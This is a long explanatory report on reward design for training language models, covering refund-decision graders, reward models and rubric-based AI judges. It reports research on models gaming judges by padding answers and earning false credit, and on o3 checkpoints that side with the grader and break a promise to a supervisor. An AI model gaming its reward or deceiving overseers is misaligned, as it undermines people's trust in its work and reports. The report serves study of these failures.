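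US federal law gives online buyers no general right to cancel a purchase because they changed their mind. The Cooling-Off Rule from the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, gives buyers three days to cancel certain sales, such as those made at their home, but it excludes sales made entirely online. FindLaw, a legal information site, says that no state law requires a refund for a change of mind either, although shops must take back defective goods and follow their own sales terms.

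State refund rules still differ in the details. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General lists refund rights for telemarketing and door-to-door sales. California's *Civil Code section 1723*, as published by Public.Law, requires shops to display their policy if they don't offer refunds or exchanges for at least seven days. If a shop doesn't post a notice, a default seven-day return policy applies, according to Los Angeles County's consumer affairs department (DCBA).

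The reward for a refund decision therefore has the form r(task, answer, context), where the task is the customer's message and the answer is the agent's reply. The context is everything else that determines whether the reply is right, such as the country, the product, the delivery date and the shop's policy. Hidden context is any part of the context that the model or the grader doesn't see.

Say the shop refuses these requests wherever the law allows, and refusing is correct in 70% of cases. If the agent can't see the country and refuses with probability q, its average reward is:

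average reward = 0.7 × q + 0.3 × (1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4 × q

The score is highest when q is 1, so the best single policy is to refuse everyone, which scores 0.7. Refusing 70% of customers at random would score only 0.58. If the agent can see the country, it can score 1.0.

GRPO would lead the agent to refuse everyone, because it reinforces refusals in American cases and refunds in European ones, and the American cases are more than twice as common. Eventually all eight attempts at every request are refusals, every advantage is zero, and the agent stops learning. A larger model or more training wouldn't raise the score above 0.7, though someone who saw it stuck there might think the task was hard and needed one or the other.

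The problem is harder to notice if the grader doesn't know the country and applies US law to everyone:

| Who sees the country | Policy with the highest reward | Reward in training | Decisions that are really correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and grader | Follow local law | 1.0 | 100% |
| Grader only | Refuse everyone | 0.7 | 70% |
| Agent only | Refuse everyone | 1.0 | 70% |
| Nobody | Refuse everyone | 1.0 | 70% |

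In the last two rows, training appears to have succeeded perfectly. An agent that saw the country and followed the local law would score only 0.7 with this grader, so training would teach it to ignore the country.

Training can also teach the agent to guess the country from the customer's language. Suppose all the American customers and half of the Europeans write in English. An agent that refuses requests in English and grants the rest is right 85% of the time, and all its mistakes affect Europeans who write in English.

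The agent would do better to ask for the country. Knowing it raises the average reward by 0.3, so asking is worthwhile if the penalty for a question is less than that. But a verifier that grades a single reply gives no reward for a question. To learn to ask, the agent would have to practise with a real or simulated customer who answers.

### Which country do models assume?

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) tested what models do when nobody names a country. They wrote 60 short prompts on subjects such as unemployment insurance and gave them to seven models in English and Chinese, with three different sets of instructions. An annotator labelled all 2,520 answers by hand.

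When instructed to give a single answer, the models based 74.5% of their answers to English prompts on US rules and 53.3% of their answers to Chinese prompts on Chinese rules. The models from Chinese companies used US rules for 81.1% of the English prompts, so the developer's home country didn't explain the pattern.

Without added instructions, the models often avoided choosing a country. Those from American companies gave purely US answers to only 29.2% of the English prompts, and mostly compared several countries or kept to general principles. The added instructions pushed the models to choose one country. RLVR may do the same when a verifier accepts only one final answer, although Wang and Suresh didn't test training. Their prompts were also much shorter than most real requests, which often contain clues about the country.

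One remedy is to check whether an answer assumes the user's country. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how well models answer people's questions, includes a criterion that fails an answer for presenting US law or institutions as universal when the country is unknown. The answer can still pass if it is clearly labelled as applying to the US or includes advice to check local rules.

### Missing facts, changing standards and disagreement

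The right answer can depend on context in three ways, which need different remedies:

- Missing facts. The agent doesn't know the country, the delivery date or whether the shoes were made to order. Someone can supply these facts, or the agent can ask for them.
- Changing standards. An answer that was right last year may be wrong today. Someone has to update the rules, the verifier and any training data that relied on the old version.
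- Disagreement. Two managers know everything about a case, and one would make an exception for a loyal customer while the other wouldn't. More facts won't settle this, so someone has to decide whose view counts.

ECC-Net's *New law makes it easier to cancel online purchases* (2026) explains that from 19 June 2026, EU consumer law requires the website or app where a customer bought something to also make it easy to withdraw from the purchase. A verifier written in May to check an AI-built online shop would have been out of date by July if it didn't test for this.

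People's preferences change too. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that reinforcement learning was designed for fixed rewards, where the same action in the same situation always earns the same number. A person's judgements, however, may shift even while they are labelling a long series of examples.

A developer can resolve some disagreements about the right answer by recording whose standard applies. If one shop has a generous policy and another has a strict one, an agent that is told which shop it is working for can follow that shop's policy. But if the managers of a single shop disagree, giving the agent the shop's name doesn't help.

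### How a reward model can overrule a minority

Developers often combine comparisons from many people into a single reward model without telling it who made each one. The rater's identity is then hidden context. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the reward model learns from such data. They proved that the standard method ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from the theory of voting. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another answer. (The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair of answers is equally likely to come up.)

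Suppose raters compare three replies to an American customer who has changed their mind. Of the raters, 70% think generous refunds push up prices and slightly prefer a refusal. The other 30% live on tight budgets and badly need their money back. The table shows how much each group values each reply:

| Reply | Value to the 70% | Value to the 30% | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
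| Refusal | 3 | −10 | −0.9 | 0.7 |
| Store credit | 2 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Full refund | 1 | 5 | 2.2 | 0.3 |

The refusal wins 70% of its comparisons with each of the other replies, so its Borda count is 0.7. The reward model ranks it first, although it has the lowest average value. The minority loses because a comparison shows which reply a rater prefers but not by how much. If the 30% cared only slightly about refunds, the raters would make the same choices.

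Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data. Their own example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which barely benefits the majority and badly harms the students who need the money.

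*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can fail to select an option that beats every other one head-to-head. Suppose 60% of raters rank a refusal first, store credit second and a full refund last, while 40% rank store credit first, a full refund second and a refusal last. The refusal beats each alternative by 60 to 40, but its Borda count is 0.6. Store credit has 0.7, because everyone prefers it to a full refund. If the developer left full refunds out of the comparisons, the refusal would win. The choice of answers to compare can therefore decide which one the reward model scores highest.

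Hidden context does less harm when it only adds the same kind of random variation to each answer's value, because the Borda count then generally gives the same ranking as the average. When the two rankings differ, the average isn't always the better guide. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it can be dangerous to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences.

One proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, has the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that hidden context matters. A test of the method used data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels showing which criterion each rater had used. Differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

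The range can also make a reward model more cautious. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, a standard reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25.1% of the time. A distributional model that judged each answer by the bottom end of its range did so 13.4% of the time, and was only slightly worse at judging helpfulness. But judging answers by their worst scores favours whoever objects most strongly. The method can reveal a disagreement, but developers still have to choose how to resolve it.

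### Judges and reward models across languages and cultures

AI judges, language models that grade other models' work, have become much more consistent across languages at checking answers. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) gave five models the same material in different languages, 25 in all, and measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The average was about 0.3.

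This figure makes the judges look worse than they were. Every answer in the test was correct, so a good judge would mark almost all of them correct, and kappa can be very low when nearly all the verdicts are the same. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 was right 97.7% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.14.

*Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) tested AI judges on right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in 23 languages. GPT-6.1 gave the same verdict as in English 97.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.95. Jev, a much cheaper judge, matched its own English verdicts 93.4% of the time on average but only 77.5% in Yoruba. In languages with little training data, most of Jev's additional errors came from accepting wrong answers that it had rejected in English. Reinforcement learning with Jev as the judge would reward a model for those answers.

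The judges did much worse when there was no answer key. In tests covering 47 language varieties, all three picked the response that people had rated higher only 72% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the errors may reflect disagreement among people rather than poor judgement by the models.

Reward models can also perform better in some languages than in others. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that one model scored 78.1% in German, 75.9% in English and 67.6% in Arabic on a test covering ten cultures.

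Unstated customs are a harder test. In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected 1,636 cultural norms and turned them into social situations from 19 cultures, without stating the norms. They trained a reward model on these situations and compared it with seven general-purpose reward models by having each choose the best of 16 replies.

On a separate test called CultureForest, picking a reply at random scored 56.9. All seven general reward models scored lower, from 54.5 to 56.2, and each did worse when choosing from 16 replies than from eight. The specialised model scored 60.2. It also came first on the researchers' own test, but that is weaker evidence because an AI evaluator scored the replies used to train the model, and the test results also depended on AI scores.

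Yuan and colleagues then used the reward models in GRPO training. A small model's CultureForest score rose from 56.2 to 57.6 with the specialised reward model but fell to 24.0 with a general one. Training with the general reward model still improved the small model's scores on two other cultural tests, so the fall may have more to do with which answers score well on CultureForest than with a general loss of cultural knowledge.

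### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward to a contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would say what the worker gets for every action in every possible situation. Real contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee all the situations, writing them down is expensive, and a court can't verify everything that matters. The parties may also prefer to leave some questions open until they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers of rewards face much the same obstacles, so a badly specified reward is normal rather than an accident.

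Human contracts still work because law and custom fill the gaps. In one example, a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. Breaking a vase doesn't reduce the reward, so the robot knocks over one that is in its path. A human worker with the same contract would walk around the vase because she knows she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed, even though none of this is written in the contract. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms.

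Designers can't add all the implied terms to the reward, because those terms depend on the situation. Breaking the vase may be fine if the boxes contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, but perhaps not if the vase is sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to learn to predict which actions a community would consider wrong, and to count that against taking them.

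Today's language models are trained on a great deal of text about law and manners, and most would probably avoid breaking the vase. But further training can override what they learned from that text. Training with a grader that applies US law to everyone would lead the refund agent to refuse refunds to European customers, however well it had learned EU law.

### Can the model just read the local rules?

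When an agent only lacks facts, it can often look them up. Models can now read very long documents, and retrieval systems can search a library of laws and company policies for the relevant passages. The EU's main rules on withdrawal fit on one web page, and the shop already has the customer's address.

*CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for it. The researchers wrote 6,149 questions about how Chinese, Californian and German law treat the same facts, such as a 16-year-old buying an online membership. When a question named the jurisdiction, four leading commercial models chose the right answer 98% to 100% of the time. The scores were this high partly because the researchers kept only questions on which three other AI models had agreed.

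The same four models did much worse when they had to match each of the three jurisdictions to its legal conclusion. Claude Opus 4.8 got all three right 87% of the time, compared with 44% for GPT-5.6 and 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.6 got each individual jurisdiction right only 47% to 51% of the time. If it had only been confusing two countries' laws, it would usually have got the third one right, so the format of the task may explain some of its failures.

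Yang and colleagues also gave models a system for searching the relevant laws. It sometimes helped them choose the right answer, but it barely raised a combined score that also required the right legal sources. Training smaller models on the researchers' questions helped much more.

An agent can have access to the rules and still not learn to use them. If every training case has the same 14-day refund limit, the agent can memorise the number and ignore the policy it is given. The developer can prevent this by varying the policy between cases, so that the same message deserves a refund under one version and a refusal under another. The grader has to see the same version as the agent.

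The harder problem is that much of what the agent needs to know isn't written down. A shop's policy may require returned shoes to be unworn, while its staff routinely accept a pair that someone has worn around the house. They may also make exceptions for regular customers, or know that customers in one country mind a curt refusal more than losing the money. The agent could probably learn many of these habits from thousands of the shop's past decisions. But these records often leave out the reasons, so the agent may not be able to tell a deliberate exception from a mistake.

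Other questions have no answer yet. When a new kind of product doesn't fit the legal exceptions, the agent can predict what a court will decide, but it can't look up a ruling. And if two managers disagree about how generous to be, a longer context lets the agent read both opinions but doesn't settle the disagreement.

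## Can rubrics and AI judges replace an automatic check?

A shop's managers can write down what they want from a refund reply, and an AI judge can grade every reply against their list. Developers now use such grades to train models on many hard-to-check tasks, such as answering medical questions. This works better than asking a judge for an overall mark without criteria, and grading an attempt can cost a fraction of a cent. But in a long training run, a model can learn to satisfy the judge without giving better answers. A more accurate judge reduces this problem, but it can't make up for qualities missing from the list.

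### From a list of criteria to a reward

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one task. Training with rubrics differs from RLVR only in where the reward comes from:

1. Experts or a language model write the criteria and give each one a weight. Faults get negative weights.
2. The model makes several attempts at the task.
3. An AI judge reads each attempt and decides which criteria apply to it.
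4. A program combines the judge's marks into one reward.
5. GRPO compares the rewards and updates the model, as it would with any other reward.

For step 4, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula, which ignores the minus signs on the weights:

reward = (weights of good criteria met + weights of faults avoided) / sum of all weights

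The shop's rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Makes the right decision under local law and the shop's policy | 5 |
| Explains the reason for the decision | 3 |
| Thanks the customer for getting in touch | 1 |
| Promises something the shop doesn't offer | −4 |

The weights add up to 13, ignoring the minus sign. A reply that makes the right decision, explains it and makes no false promise scores (5 + 3 + 4) / 13 = 12/13, or 0.92. If the same reply includes a false promise, it scores (5 + 3) / 13 = 8/13, or 0.62. An empty reply scores 4/13, or 0.31, because it makes no false promise.

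The weights are a judgement about trade-offs. A reply that only makes the right decision scores 9/13. A reply that meets all three good criteria but makes a false promise scores the same, because the explanation and the thanks are together worth as much as avoiding the false promise. If the false promise had a weight of −6 instead of −4, the first reply would score higher, at 11/15 against 9/15. Unless a manager chooses the weight, the language model that writes the rubric sets it without anyone noticing.

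### Early results in medicine and science

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested the method on about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions. Two OpenAI models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question, based on a reference answer, and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The researchers set the label weights by hand, at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, judged the attempts of a 7-billion-parameter model.

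The study compared training with rubrics to training with a judge that gave each answer a mark from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Rubrics led to scores up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. These are relative gains, so a 7% gain on a score of 35 would be about 2.5 points.

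Showing the judge the whole rubric and letting it choose one overall mark gave the best results, ahead of adding up separate marks with fixed weights. But with this method, the researchers can't easily inspect how the judge trades off the criteria.

A second experiment trained on some HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others. It helps to separate the value of the rubric from the value of a reference answer:

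| What the judge used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric by people | 34.8% |

A good reference answer worked almost as well as a rubric, and a rubric based on a reference answer added another 4.2 points. If the shop already has examples of excellent replies, it could get much of a rubric's benefit by having the judge compare new replies with them.

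GPT-4o-mini also graded the models' answers on HealthBench in the main comparison, so some of the 31% gain may come from learning what this particular judge scores highly. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but more convincing, because its multiple-choice questions have an answer key.

### Programs for some criteria, judges for the rest

A hard-to-check task often has parts that a program can check. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a program for these parts and an AI judge only for the others. Suppose a model has to read the time from a photo of a clock and describe the clock. A language model picks out the time from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct time. The language model doesn't see the photo or the correct time, so it can't fill in a time that the answer never gave. An AI judge marks the description.

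Their formula also gives zero reward to any attempt that fails an essential criterion, much like the rule that rewarded short answers only if they were correct.

Yu and colleagues used rubrics to train a model on tasks with images. Its average score over 15 tests rose from 73.5 to 78.2, compared with 77.4 for ordinary RLVR on the same questions. On two other sets of training questions, rubrics beat RLVR by 1.3 and 1.7 points. These are useful but modest gains, on tasks where a program could check about 61% of the criteria.

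They also trained the judge, which raised its accuracy on individual criteria from 71.7% to 95.0%. But the marks treated as correct came from a group of leading AI models, so any mistakes those models share would count as correct. When the researchers wrote answers specifically to fool the trained judge, it still wrongly gave credit 18.0% of the time, or 21.2% without the program's checks.

### Who should write the rubric?

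Experts are expensive, so developers can use a little of their time and have an AI judge reproduce their decisions. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method, developed at the investment company Vanguard. Experts grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain their grades. The developers turn the explanations into a rubric with four weighted criteria, then compare the judge's marks with grades it wasn't given before training starts. The reward combines the rubric score with a measure of how well the search worked.

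Partial marks also waste fewer attempts, because the rewards in a group are less often identical. Bansal and colleagues found that rewards differed within only 6.5% of groups under pass-or-fail scoring, compared with 44% under the combined reward. The trained model was up to 6% better at getting useful passages into the first three search results.

However, this is weak evidence about finance. The experiment used a small model and Natural Questions, a public set of general questions with known answers. The reward also used those answers to score the search results, which the company couldn't do for a question without an answer key.

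According to a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, rubrics written by experts are the best available but hard to produce at scale. HealthBench needed 262 physicians to write 48,562 criteria, and another test took more than 10 hours of expert work per task. Rubrics written by language models are much cheaper, but they tend to focus on format and length and miss unstated requirements. In one study in the survey, replacing them with rubrics written by people made judges 27% more accurate on average. In another, carelessly generated rubrics reduced a judge's accuracy to 42.9%, from 55.6% with no rubric.

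The survey's findings seem to conflict with those of Gunjal and colleagues, whose model-written rubrics did slightly better than human-written ones. The reference answers probably explain the difference, because they had already supplied much of the expertise. Chen and colleagues also describe a medical study in which model-written rubrics, improved over several rounds, ranked answers about as consistently as physicians did, at a thousandth of the cost.

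They conclude that rubrics have limits that better writing can't remove. One proven limit is that for any fixed list of criteria, there is some goal that the resulting scores don't track at all. This is a worst case, and a rubric only needs to work for its intended task, such as handling a shop's refunds. Another limit matters more in practice. Pass-or-fail criteria are good at separating bad answers from acceptable ones, but once most attempts meet nearly all of them, the reward no longer separates good answers from excellent ones.

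Comparing answers directly may work better than grading them with a rubric. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), practising attorneys assessed AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks, at three intended levels of quality. When they chose the better of two answers, their rankings correlated with the intended order at 0.908, where 1 is a perfect match. When they graded with a rubric, the correlation was 0.150.

That gap probably overstates the advantage of comparisons. *SoK: Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), a review of legal grading, points out that the answers at each level were better or worse than those at other levels in every respect, while real answers differ in which issues they cover. Nobody had validated the rubrics on graded answers either. On US law exams, an AI judge that compared answers using a rubric did no better than one that graded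 each answer separately.

Comparisons also take more judgements than rubric grading. For eight attempts, a judge does eight rubric gradings but 28 comparisons to cover every pair, or 56 if it sees each pair in both orders.

### How small biases become large ones

AI judges have known biases. They tend to favour answers that are long, flatter the user or include a claim to be correct. When they compare two answers, the order in which they see them can affect the result. They may also favour text similar to what they generate. Chen and colleagues add that some biases come from features of the instructions, such as the order of the criteria, so replacing the judge with another model may not remove them.

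*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + random error

A judge's random errors, like a verifier's, do less harm than a bias, which rewards the same feature every time. GRPO can give even a tiny bias as much influence as a correct answer. Suppose eight replies are equally good, but a judge gives six of them 0.70 and the other two 0.71 because they end with "I have checked this carefully". The size of the gap doesn't affect GRPO's advantages, so those two replies get +1.73 and the others −0.58, the same as if two had been right and six wrong.

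Developers can easily overestimate a judge before training. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that developers adjusted their judge's instructions until it agreed with people's labels 80% of the time on a sample of 15 software projects. On the full set of 54, it agreed 51.9% of the time. Even a reliable measurement of accuracy may not be enough, since Lyu, Zhao and Qin found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) that a judge's ordinary accuracy doesn't predict whether a model will learn to exploit it during training.

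Researchers knew about this problem before rubrics became popular. In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained models against a reward model and measured the results with a second, "gold" reward model that stood in for true quality. The gold score rose and then fell as training continued, according to Yang, Guo and colleagues in *Rubric Dropout* (2026). Researchers responded by improving the reward model, for example by combining several, according to *RubricArmor* (2026). *RubricArmor* instead proposes repairing faults in the rubric before training starts.

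### When the judge makes mistakes

A model that scores well on a rubric without improving may be exploiting either the judge's mistakes or gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI designed a study to distinguish between the two.

Researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters four times, once for each combination of subject (medicine or science) and judge (the weak GPT-4o-mini or the strong GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models from different companies then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. The panel played no part in training, so the model could not learn the panel's weaknesses.

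Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had just started to get credit. They calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credit the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% |
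| New credit the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |

With the weak judge, most of the model's apparent progress late in training was false. The strong judge still made mistakes, but they didn't become more common. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in the same way on medical questions, so the problem wasn't limited to one small model.

A judge can agree with the panel on 83% of marks and still be wrong about most new credit. This is probably partly because a model soon runs out of criteria that it can easily meet. Genuine gains then become rarer, and mistaken credit can outnumber them, just as wrong programs can outnumber right ones among those that pass their tests.

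The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of roughly equal size. If a criterion requires the reply to give the return deadline and say who pays the postage, a judge might accept a reply that gives only the deadline, assume the reply implied the rest, or give credit for any mention of returns. Both judges made these mistakes in similar proportions, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

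On HealthBench, which served as a separate check, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its improvement to the end.

### When the rubric leaves something out

The study's other result is more worrying because it came from the run with the strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare medical answers from before and after training. The panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when it didn't.

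The panel also scored several qualities from 1 to 7 without the rubric. Training changed them as follows:

| Quality | Change |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics help to explain this. About 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was on things it should avoid or get right. Listing the facts that a good medical answer mentions is much easier than listing every false or irrelevant thing a bad one might add. The model therefore learned to include more, and its answers became 2.8 times as long and contained more false claims. As with the builder's bonus, the reward covered what was easy to measure, in this case completeness, and largely ignored accuracy.

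The size of the effect should be treated with caution. In the comparison without a rubric, the panel had instructions to favour a short, accurate answer over a longer one with several mistakes, which would count against the trained model. Each training run was done only once, and the panel consisted of AI models rather than doctors. Still, taste alone probably doesn't explain the drop in factual correctness.

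In the run with the strong judge, the HealthBench score stayed high and didn't reveal this problem. HealthBench is also a rubric, with 76% of its weight on things an answer should contain. It therefore has the same gap as the training reward and can't detect what the model learned to neglect.

### Longer training and a partial remedy

Yang and colleagues followed models for longer, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge whose scores weren't used in training. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Strictness alone could explain why the stronger judge's scores were lower, but not why they fell while the training judge's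 rose.

Their remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. All attempts at the same question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing on the steps that ignore that criterion, while an answer that is better in many ways still gets a high reward.

With half of the criteria left out, the stronger judge's average score late in training rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the remedy. The method also can't add a quality that isn't in the rubric.

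Stopping earlier would avoid much of the damage, but the training judge's score doesn't show when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't need a second judge. They had the model answer questions with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. When this gap stopped shrinking, the panel's scores had usually stopped rising too. The signal and the panel's scores peaked within 100 steps of each other in all four main runs.

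### Models that side with the grader

Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to work out what its grader rewards and do that, even if users or developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It's difficult to detect because, whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour, a reward-seeking model behaves the same way as one that aims to help the user.

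The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader:

1. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos. In these, the grader rewards one style of code and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
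3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how far their behaviour followed the grader's supposed preference.

They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers, though the trend was strong on some tests and weak or mixed on others. The models' choices changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other.

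Another experiment was about honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed that tool to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often each version broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
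|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested only that condition would have concluded that training had made the model more trustworthy.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method by training other models, each to please one known party. The method usually identified the right party, though it had trouble with a model trained to please users. It also measured a gap of 86 percentage points in the behaviour of a model that had learned to cheat on tests, compared with 33 for the same model without this training.

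The o3 results come from a single training run of an older model, before the safety training a released model would get. The researchers tested several other explanations for the trend, including that the later versions had absorbed the documents better, and found that none accounted for it.

The grader in the documents was an automatic code checker of the kind RLVR uses, so replacing AI judges with programs wouldn't necessarily prevent reward-seeking. AI judges may offer more opportunities for it because they can reward an answer for sounding right, but the study didn't compare the two kinds of grader.

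### When is a judge good enough?

AI judges are usually affordable. Suppose a judge reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500 for each attempt. At the prices that Yang and colleagues list, grading one attempt costs about $0.0006 with GPT-4o-mini and $0.0135 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Grading as many attempts as R1-Zero made would cost about $3,200 with GPT-4o-mini or $72,000 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Human experts who took ten minutes per attempt at $100 an hour would cost $88 million. The stronger AI judge is too expensive for many academic experiments, but a large developer could easily afford it.

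Agreement with experts is also fairly good. Mahmoud and colleagues compared AI judges with medical and science experts on whether answers met particular criteria. They used a score that gives equal weight to passes and failures, with a maximum of 100:

| Judge | Medicine | Science | Long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 | The panel's scores stop rising while the judge's keep rising |
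| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 | The two stay close, but answers get worse in ways the rubric misses |
| Panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 | Not used for training |

The better judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. But GPT-4o-mini scores only four to six points lower than GPT-OSS-120B, and the two behaved very differently in training. A developer who compared them only on existing answers might reasonably choose the cheaper one and discover 200 steps into training that it was a poor choice.

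An AI judge is therefore most useful for short training runs, on tasks where a good answer mostly depends on including the right things. For longer runs, the developer needs a grader that the model never trains against, and that grader should sometimes work without the rubric. People should also check some of the answers, because AI judges can share the same blind spots.

The refund shop could have a program check the amount, a strong AI judge score the explanation, and its managers compare a few hundred old and new replies every week. If the managers start to prefer the old replies, training has gone on too long, whatever the judge's scores are. The managers would notice padding and false promises, but like the judge, they would see only the reply, so they would have to guess whether the customer will come back.

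## Do gains on checkable tasks carry over to work that is hard to check?

If training on maths and code also made a model better at deciding refunds, a shop using it for that wouldn't need a reward for good refund decisions. In experiments with small models, gains have spread between maths and code but seldom to law, medicine or finance. The leading models of late 2026 are improving at work that people have to grade, but they still fall short of experts. The evidence doesn't yet show whether they will catch up with experts or level off.

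### Training on one subject and testing on others

Transfer means improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) looked for it in two ways. The first was to compare 18 openly available models before and after reinforcement learning, on 16 benchmarks in maths, code and knowledge-heavy subjects such as medicine, law and finance. The models had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and for most of them the reinforcement learning used maths, code or both.

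On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others. A few models strongly affect these averages. One model with 7 billion parameters gained 30 points in code, which it had trained on, and lost 23 points elsewhere, while a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family gained about 25 points both in code and elsewhere. The medians, which are less affected by extreme results, show a weaker version of the same pattern, with a gain of 1.7 points and a loss of 2.5.

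The averages also give more weight to benchmarks with more questions. Outside code, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 11% to 80% on school maths problems and from 23% to 76% on fact checking, but its accuracy on a legal benchmark fell from 62% to 18%, which outweighed both gains in the average. Changes this large may reflect whether a model gives its answers in the expected format more than how well it reasons.

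Models trained on maths, code or both gained an average of 11.1 points in maths and 5.8 in code, but lost an average of 0.3 in the knowledge-heavy subjects.

These 18 models differed in many ways besides their training subject, so Hu and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, each on 40,000 problems from a single area:

- The maths copy got better at maths and code, and worse at the knowledge-heavy tests.
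- The code copy got better at code, and worse at the knowledge-heavy tests.
- The knowledge copy got better at maths, stayed about the same at code, and got worse at the knowledge-heavy tests.

None of the three models had a statistically significant overall gain outside the area it was trained on. A different model, with 3 billion parameters, did slightly better. After training on maths, it gained 6.5 points in maths and 1.4 points elsewhere.

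The knowledge copy's result is the most surprising, because its reward rose by 71% during training. Hu and colleagues suggest that knowledge-heavy subjects have too little in common for practice in some to help with others. To measure this, they had one AI model solve 1,470 tasks and another label each step of the working, for example as planning or checking. On a scale where 0 means the same mix of steps, maths differed from code by 0.18 and from the knowledge-heavy subjects by 0.29, while code differed from the knowledge-heavy subjects by 0.69.

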